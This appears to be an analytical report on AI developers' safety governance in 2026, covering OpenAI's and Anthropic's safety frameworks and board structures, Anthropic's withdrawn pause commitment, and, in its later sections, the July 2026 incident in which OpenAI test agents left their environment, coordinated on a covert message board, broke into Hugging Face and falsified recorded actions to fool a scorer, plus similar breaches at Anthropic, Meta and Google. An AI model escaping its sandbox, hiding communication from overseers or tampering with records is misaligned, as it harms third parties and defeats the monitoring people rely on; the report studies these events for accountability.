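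In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's own models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was the departure of the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro. He had held the job for about five months and moved to work on AI that improves itself. Both sides agree that senior researchers now separately handle biological risk, cybersecurity and self-improvement. According to OpenAI, they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

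OpenAI may well be right that the team still exists. But frequent changes of leadership still do damage, because each new head has to learn which warnings the last one was following up. Obsolete reports that OpenAI had already moved an earlier senior safety leader, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, and that Lilian Weng, its safety lead, left that November.

### Separate teams or specialists in every team

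Closing a safety team does not necessarily make a company less careful. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes the case for embedding specialists among the engineers. A central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may know less about a model than the people building it. An embedded specialist hears about design choices while they are still easy to change, and can explain dangers to colleagues who already know and trust her.

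The same closeness makes it harder for her to object. If the manager who wants to launch on Tuesday also decides her bonus, she may persuade herself that a doubtful test result is good enough. A separate team has its own manager to defend it. Regulators, journalists and staff can also hold it responsible more easily, because they know whose judgement to question when something goes wrong.

Splitting the work by subject can also hide risks that come from a combination of capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to hack well and act for long periods without direction might evade the company's monitoring, and so weaken its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might consider the hacking manageable, and a colleague might think the same about the model's independence, so somebody has to consider the two together.

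The Next Web presents these as arguments and gives no data on which arrangement has worked better. A separate team can still be weak, as Superalignment was, because it depended on the company's executives for computers despite having famous leaders and its own name. Google's Ethical AI team similarly needed the company's permission to publish. It is probably better to put specialists among the engineers, have a safety chief outside the product teams decide the specialists' pay and promotion, and let the specialists take objections to the advisory group without their colleagues' approval. The structure OpenAI describes, in which the researchers all report to Jain, could fit this if she can resist pressure from the executives above her.

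### What two attorneys general obtained

The crisis of 2023 also started OpenAI's effort to change its legal structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company wanted a structure more familiar to investors, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees and campaigners protested, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, investigated. OpenAI then revised the plan.

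In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made its business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Fortune (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The Foundation owns about 26% of the shares and appoints and removes the company's directors.

The two officials agreed not to oppose the plan in return for 20 concessions. In an agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI accepted that its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cites a statement from the Delaware attorney general that the Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025),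 within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are firmer than the promise of computing power or Google's list of forbidden uses, because officials outside the company negotiated them and can complain if OpenAI ignores them. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

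Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That may be too strong. The board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, and executives might also hold back a model because they expect the committee to object, which outsiders would never see. But it is hard to rely on a power that nobody has visibly used. When OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August 2026, it did not say who had made the decision, so the committee's influence is unclear even in that case.

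At the time of the restructuring, the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, except that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the opposition, argued that this overlap greatly undermines the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors, because its board members would have to dismiss themselves. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* cites experts who saw many other ways for the business to end up in charge.

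The duty to consider only the mission also allows a director to approve a risky release, without considering shareholders, if they sincerely believe that the world is safer if OpenAI builds AGI first. Kokotajlo told Goldman that companies naturally conclude that humanity benefits if they win the race, because their incentives favour that conclusion. The Preparedness Framework already lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more careful than the rival.

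### A critic joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and tested advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. With him and Kolter, the Foundation had the two separate directors Delaware had asked for, about seven weeks before the deadline.

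He has kept his government post but will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, though the government loses one of its most experienced testers.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He argued that AI might soon do all the work of AI researchers, and that each improvement would then produce better researchers and faster progress. He also wrote that companies train their models to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they are doing. Rapid progress would leave less time to correct this and make a failure more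 harmful. He roughly estimated the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

He also wrote that a developer can do a good deal alone, including slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about the risks, and that outsiders should judge every company by behaviour they can verify. By November he was more alarmed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said of the companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

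In 2023 Altman reportedly tried to remove a director over an academic paper. Three years later a director could publicly call for the industry to stop some of its central work and remain on the board, which suggests that OpenAI has become more tolerant of dissent, at least among directors. But Christiano is only one member of a committee and would have to persuade the others before it could block a release. The committee might now find more support among the staff than the old board did, since many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have come to doubt that the strongest internal models are safe to release. However, OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its employees, whose support the committee would need, stand to gain from a successful sale.

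## Anthropic: a pause commitment withdrawn and a limit on use defended

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had ever required the company to stop training. Around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it kept refusing when the government penalised it.

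### The 2023 policy, step by step

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework published by an AI developer. Anthropic (2023) wrote it to prevent catastrophes, meaning events in which a model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on biosafety levels, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level.

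| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be much use | Basic security, rules for users, and tests for signs of the next level |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or begins to be able to copy itself and act alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; experts try to get dangerous help from the model and fail |
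| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this before it trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined at the same time |

The policy required Anthropic to have the security measures for a given level ready before it trained or stored a model of that level. The measures against misuse had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. The policy therefore covered training and internal deployment as well as release.

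Anthropic planned to test a model during training each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to produce an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. To use invented numbers, if a model became dangerous at 600 units and the tests gave a warning from 100, a test at 99 units would find nothing, but the next, at 396, would give a warning while there was still time to stop.

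If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, it would write better tests before resuming. If the danger was close, it would not resume until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

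Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning would cause a "race to the bottom". It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

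### One threshold in practice

The clearest example of a threshold at work is the one for weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. The burden of proof was therefore on the people who wanted to launch, as it was meant to be at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

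In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, like those it later put on Fable 5, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on this work and later led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The work needed help from busy people in many departments, some of whom doubted the danger, and a published goal made it harder for them to put it off. He is less sure that the work deserved so much effort.

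The threshold proved very hard to measure. More than nine months later, after paying for a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue that they are harmless. But passing these tests does not show that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon. Laboratory studies are slower, and more powerful models are available by the time they end.

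Anthropic also adjusted its rules as it went along. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal. Few companies volunteer such details, and Weick and Sutcliffe found that organisations that rarely have large failures look hard at small ones. But Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the deadline from three months to six. Later, in the month it activated ASL-3, it changed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users.

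### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment, but turned stronger measures, such as security that could keep out a government's hackers, into recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

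In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic offered more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public but not binding. One goal is to become better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. By April it had met two goals, including launching research into unconventional kinds of security. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports cover unreleased models if these add significant risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, write that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

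Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out something important. The threshold is very high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If models had been improving ninefold a year by Anthropic's measure, doubling that speed would mean improving eighty-one-fold a year.

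The old policy also had a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed that threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it was not avoiding the subject. But outsiders have no good way to tell whether it dropped the threshold because it was badly drawn or because it had become inconvenient.

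The new version does include some promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
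| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's list of cases leaves out one in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this case the most likely and assumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in unlisted cases.

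Anthropic has held back a model without a rule requiring it to. Version 3.0 of its policy removed all mention of hacking, which the previous version had listed as a danger under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. No threshold in the policy required that decision, which depended on the judgement of the people in charge.

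### Who decides under the current version

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, most recently on 8 July. The policy gives roles to officials and bodies including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect a majority of Anthropic's board and may not directly own shares in the company.

| Who | Role | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on training and release | Yes |
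| Board of directors | Hears of those decisions afterwards; approves changes to the policy | Usually not in advance |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives regular briefings; can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers; gives advice on changes to the policy | Usually not in advance |
| Outside reviewers | Comment on Risk Reports; check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures | No |

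The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and makes sure the work has enough resources. As at OpenAI, executives make the decision and directors learn of it. But if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because the company will be most tempted to excuse itself in that situation, although Anthropic also judges whether the argument about rivals played a major part in its decision.

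The Trust gained its powers over outside review only in April. In July Anthropic reduced staff access to its complete Risk Reports. Everyone with regular clearance used to receive them, but now the company promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly edited version. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. Few people dispute this. Anthropic also argues that if it stopped, others would carry on. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, which is easy to believe. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within a year.

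The next premise is much less certain. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 4.9%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 3.9%. But if the other four become less careful as a result and their risks rise to 1.3% each, the total rises to 5.1%. In this example, Anthropic is right only if its absence would raise each rival's risk by more than about a quarter, to above 1.25%, and nobody has measured such an effect.

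Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its competitors. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies copied its safeguards against biological weapons. But it had that influence while its promises were strict. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now weaken their promises too, without adding the reports and roadmaps that Anthropic did.

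Karnofsky also argues that a pause would fail as a warning. Anthropic often cannot show that a risk is low, but it also cannot yet show convincingly that the risk is high, so he thinks governments and competitors would see a pause as a false alarm. Williams and Freund argue instead that a costly pause would be a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might prompt others to act. Neither view is established. Biologists did persuade their colleagues to halt work over an undemonstrated danger in 1974, but those colleagues had no products to sell.

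The last premise is that the stronger safeguards are out of reach. Under the old policy, people generally understood that Anthropic would one day have to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance this would happen within two years. The research organisation RAND has said that the highest level of security is "currently not possible", and Karnofsky saw no way to get near it in time without a pause that might last years. He says everyone at the company knew that declaring a model over the threshold for these safeguards could be extremely damaging, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it was below the threshold. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

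This is probably the best reason for the change, because a company that dreads a test's result is poorly suited to run the test. It is also a good reason to have someone else run it. Mowshowitz cites a commenter, aysja, who argued that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed.

### People who had relied on the promise

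Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Other commenters said that people had based career choices on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

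He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. In his defence, the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version, from October 2024, also widened the exception for emergencies. It said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

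But Anthropic's staff had defended the promise in much firmer terms. Mowshowitz reprints an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who had read the policy would know it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, and never claimed that they could not change. Habryka answers that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Given what Anthropic told the British government, the critics' argument is stronger.

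Surprisingly few of them wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than waiting until a pause was due. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first but came to accept the decision for a similar reason. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would use its own exception to avoid keeping.

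The harder criticism is that a limit which yields to competition stops applying just when it is needed. A developer with a long lead loses little by pausing and might do so anyway. When a rival is close, a developer has more to lose by pausing and is most tempted to skip a test, and that is when the new version releases Anthropic from its promise. The people making the decision also stand to gain from it. Commenters pointed out that a public sale of Anthropic's shares would make its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a billionaire, and Karnofsky too through his marriage to one of the founders. Their financial interest is a reason to want somebody without shares to check the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

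### Pause commitments at other developers

The other leading developers' policies already gave them flexibility. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a less careful rival releases a dangerous model, and Google DeepMind's original framework allowed alternatives to a pause. Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment was unusual because it explicitly ruled out using competitors as an excuse.

Company leaders say it would be easier to slow down together. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that early in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. In July Hassabis proposed a watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown. Karnofsky doubts that a voluntary industry-wide pause is achievable, but if one looked possible, he would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk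 systems.

The companies could test one another's sincerity without giving up much. Each could publish the conditions under which it would stop if the others did, and name an outside body to decide when they had been met. Anthropic has partly done this by promising to match careful rivals, but Anthropic itself decides whether the rivals are careful enough.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how a customer could use existing models. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions beyond those in law. Google, OpenAI and others eventually agreed to the government's terms, but Anthropic did not. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to exclude a company from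 defence contracts.

Anthropic was large enough to bear the direct loss of business. The label was more serious because it marked an American company as a danger to its own government, and Anthropic has spent much of the year contesting it in court.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

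That reasoning could matter to every developer. In June Anthropic relied on its ability to alter a released model when it changed the safeguards on Fable 5. The appeals court treated much the same ability as a reason to distrust a military supplier. A general could understandably object to software that its maker could alter during a war. But if the armed forces buy only from companies that give up control, their suppliers will be unable to enforce any limit on use.

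Anthropic's limits also allow much military work. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Pentagon's Maven system, by then supplied by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

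A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably checking them at once, so the time spent on each is unknown. But at that pace, a ban on fully autonomous weapons may do little to ensure careful human review. If an officer approves a long list of targets that a machine has proposed, a human has made the final decision and the contract's limit is intact, however little time the officer had to think. The limit on surveillance is also narrow, since it protects only Americans.

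### Why one limit held

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone seems to apply to its refusal to sign with the Pentagon as well. The refusal left the work to competitors that had accepted weaker terms, and the armed forces could still get AI for the uses Anthropic objected to. Yet Anthropic did not conclude that it should sign and try to be a good influence.

The main difference is probably how much Anthropic stood to lose. Losing one customer, even an important one, left it free to sell to everyone else and to keep training new models. After a long pause, it might no longer have been among the leading developers, a position it regards as the source of its influence. The two decisions are consistent with Anthropic's own reasoning. But they suggest that the company keeps to limits when it can survive doing so, and the most dangerous models may call for a limit that it thinks it could not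 survive.

The limit on use also had much clearer requirements than the pause commitment. A contract either permits autonomous weapons or it doesn't, whereas Anthropic spent months unable to say whether a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. The Pentagon made its demand publicly, so giving in would have been an obvious retreat. The pause commitment had no counterparty, so Anthropic could choose when to rewrite it and how to explain the change, which its board approved. Mowshowitz's lesson from the two cases is to put more hope in a stand that a company takes now than in one it says it will take later.

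### What the share structure protects

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Under the structure in the filing, as Fortune described it, the new shareholders will have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the directors. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders can outvote all the other shareholders together, because they hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

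This protects Anthropic from pressure that most public companies face. If it delays a model or turns down a contract, angry shareholders cannot replace most of the board or force the founders to sell. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not weaken their control because their votes come from the special share.

Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive to raise money for computers. OpenAI's board learned in 2023 that employees and a large investor can have great influence without any formal power. The structure also doesn't protect Anthropic's limits from the founders. The Trust could in principle choose directors who would resist the founders, but under the current policy the directors need only consult the Trust before they change the safety rules, and Mowshowitz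 sees little reason in its composition or past conduct to rely on it.

The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended.

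## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using other software) that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left the environment they were supposed to stay in and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models and tools. Employees had seen agents breaking the rules of their tests more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI had a safety framework, an advisory group and a board committee, but whether the tests continued depended on the people watching them and whom they told.

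Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI wrote in the first that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the second it wrote "could have".

### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
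|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Tests continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
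| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Responders connected their own agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

In May, the team had noticed agents messaging each other and using the internet when this was forbidden, both of which mattered later. Yet in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI does not explain whom the team told, if anyone, or who could have stopped the tests at that point. It plans to clarify who may pause a run and who may approve a restart, so an employee who wanted a halt in May may not have known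 whom to ask.

The June alert came two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face's systems and was probably the best chance to prevent it. Responders already knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff had at least some practical authority, since the test continued after they advised against stopping it.

In July the security team treated the outage as a security fault and handled it well as one. It took the damaged service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Rebuilding the service also accidentally wiped the message board. This removed the visible sign of the problem but did not change the models' behaviour, and they had a new board by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that "we weren't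 aware of the agent covert comms at that point". But OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to the board eight days before the July investigation began.

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found the break-in first but did not know who was behind it. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert at OpenAI and the first steps to stop the tests. The company then moved quickly and told the public one day after finding the connection.

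### Why the tests went on

Some employees blamed haste. Months before the breach, two of them emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the employees' messages. Staff who spoke to WIRED in August also described a rush to release models.

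Haste would explain why OpenAI did not monitor the tests more closely. It already had software that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI had also switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. This is a sensible way to test, but it makes monitoring more important. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test when given ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

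But a launch date does not fully explain the decisions in June and July, because an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, played a smaller part. Deadlines for one model can still put pressure on people testing another, but OpenAI's documents do not show that this happened.

OpenAI attributes the missed warnings mostly to divided responsibility. It writes that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither its usual safety nor its usual security categories, so recognising the problem takes people from several teams. In July the security staff saw a break-in and closed the holes. Somebody who studied model behaviour might have asked why agents with separate tasks were communicating. Anyone who had put the reports together on 5 July would have known that agents had been breaking the same rules for almost six weeks,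 and that an earlier alert had led to the same kind of test.

The signs may also have looked routine. OpenAI calls it "a constant effort" to combat reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. The staff were used to models that cheat, and in a test of hacking skill, an alarm about hacking can look like evidence that the test is working. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where the shuttle's engineers accepted damaged seals over several years and wrote down their reasons. The evidence for it at OpenAI is much thinner, because the staff had only eight weeks and the company has not published their reasoning.

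OpenAI may have misjudged what its agents could do. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Someone who thinks an agent is too weak to get far has little reason to interrupt a test when the agent probes the limits of its environment. The company's training had also made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding models after they exploited parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that this behaviour had become more common during a training run.

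Divided responsibility is the best-supported explanation for July, because OpenAI admits that the people in charge lacked a fact that others in the company had. In June, the responders did know about the board, so it seems more likely that they considered it routine or had a low opinion of the agents' abilities. Haste would have made both mistakes easier by leaving people less time to ask another team. It is hard to conclude more because, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains, OpenAI's report gives essentially no account of what its employees were thinking.

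### What the independent reviewers could examine

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at the company and took no payment from it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent by them. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

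The reviewers' findings suggest that a monitor could have caught the agents easily. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined anyway. The records of their actions were less reliable than this reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, always on a small scale. They did this to fool the automated scorer, and the reviewers found no case where an agent said it was trying to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

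The reviewers could not determine who had ignored which warnings. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their terms excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the reviewers could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where they noted it. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader compared these limits to the unpublished inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal. Another replied that the plan had allowed only two days on site and that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back.

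OpenAI was unusually open in giving outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and the reviewers called this an excellent precedent. But the investigation focused on what the agents did, and the only detailed account of what the staff did comes from OpenAI itself. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

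### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers had the same kind of accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

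In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that its models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it assessed, which do not include one that British government testers reported. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

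At Anthropic, a faulty set-up gave the models a connection they should not have had, and the models had been given false information about their surroundings. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents got round restrictions that staff had deliberately imposed, and staff had seen them do so before. It is useful that Anthropic was willing to blame its models as well as the set-up, because a better configuration would not have stopped the models from being reckless.

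The number of incidents each company admits is a poor basis for ranking them, since a developer that searches its records harder will find more. Anthropic's disclosures came after OpenAI's, so they show that it was willing to report problems but not that it was quicker to notice them. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

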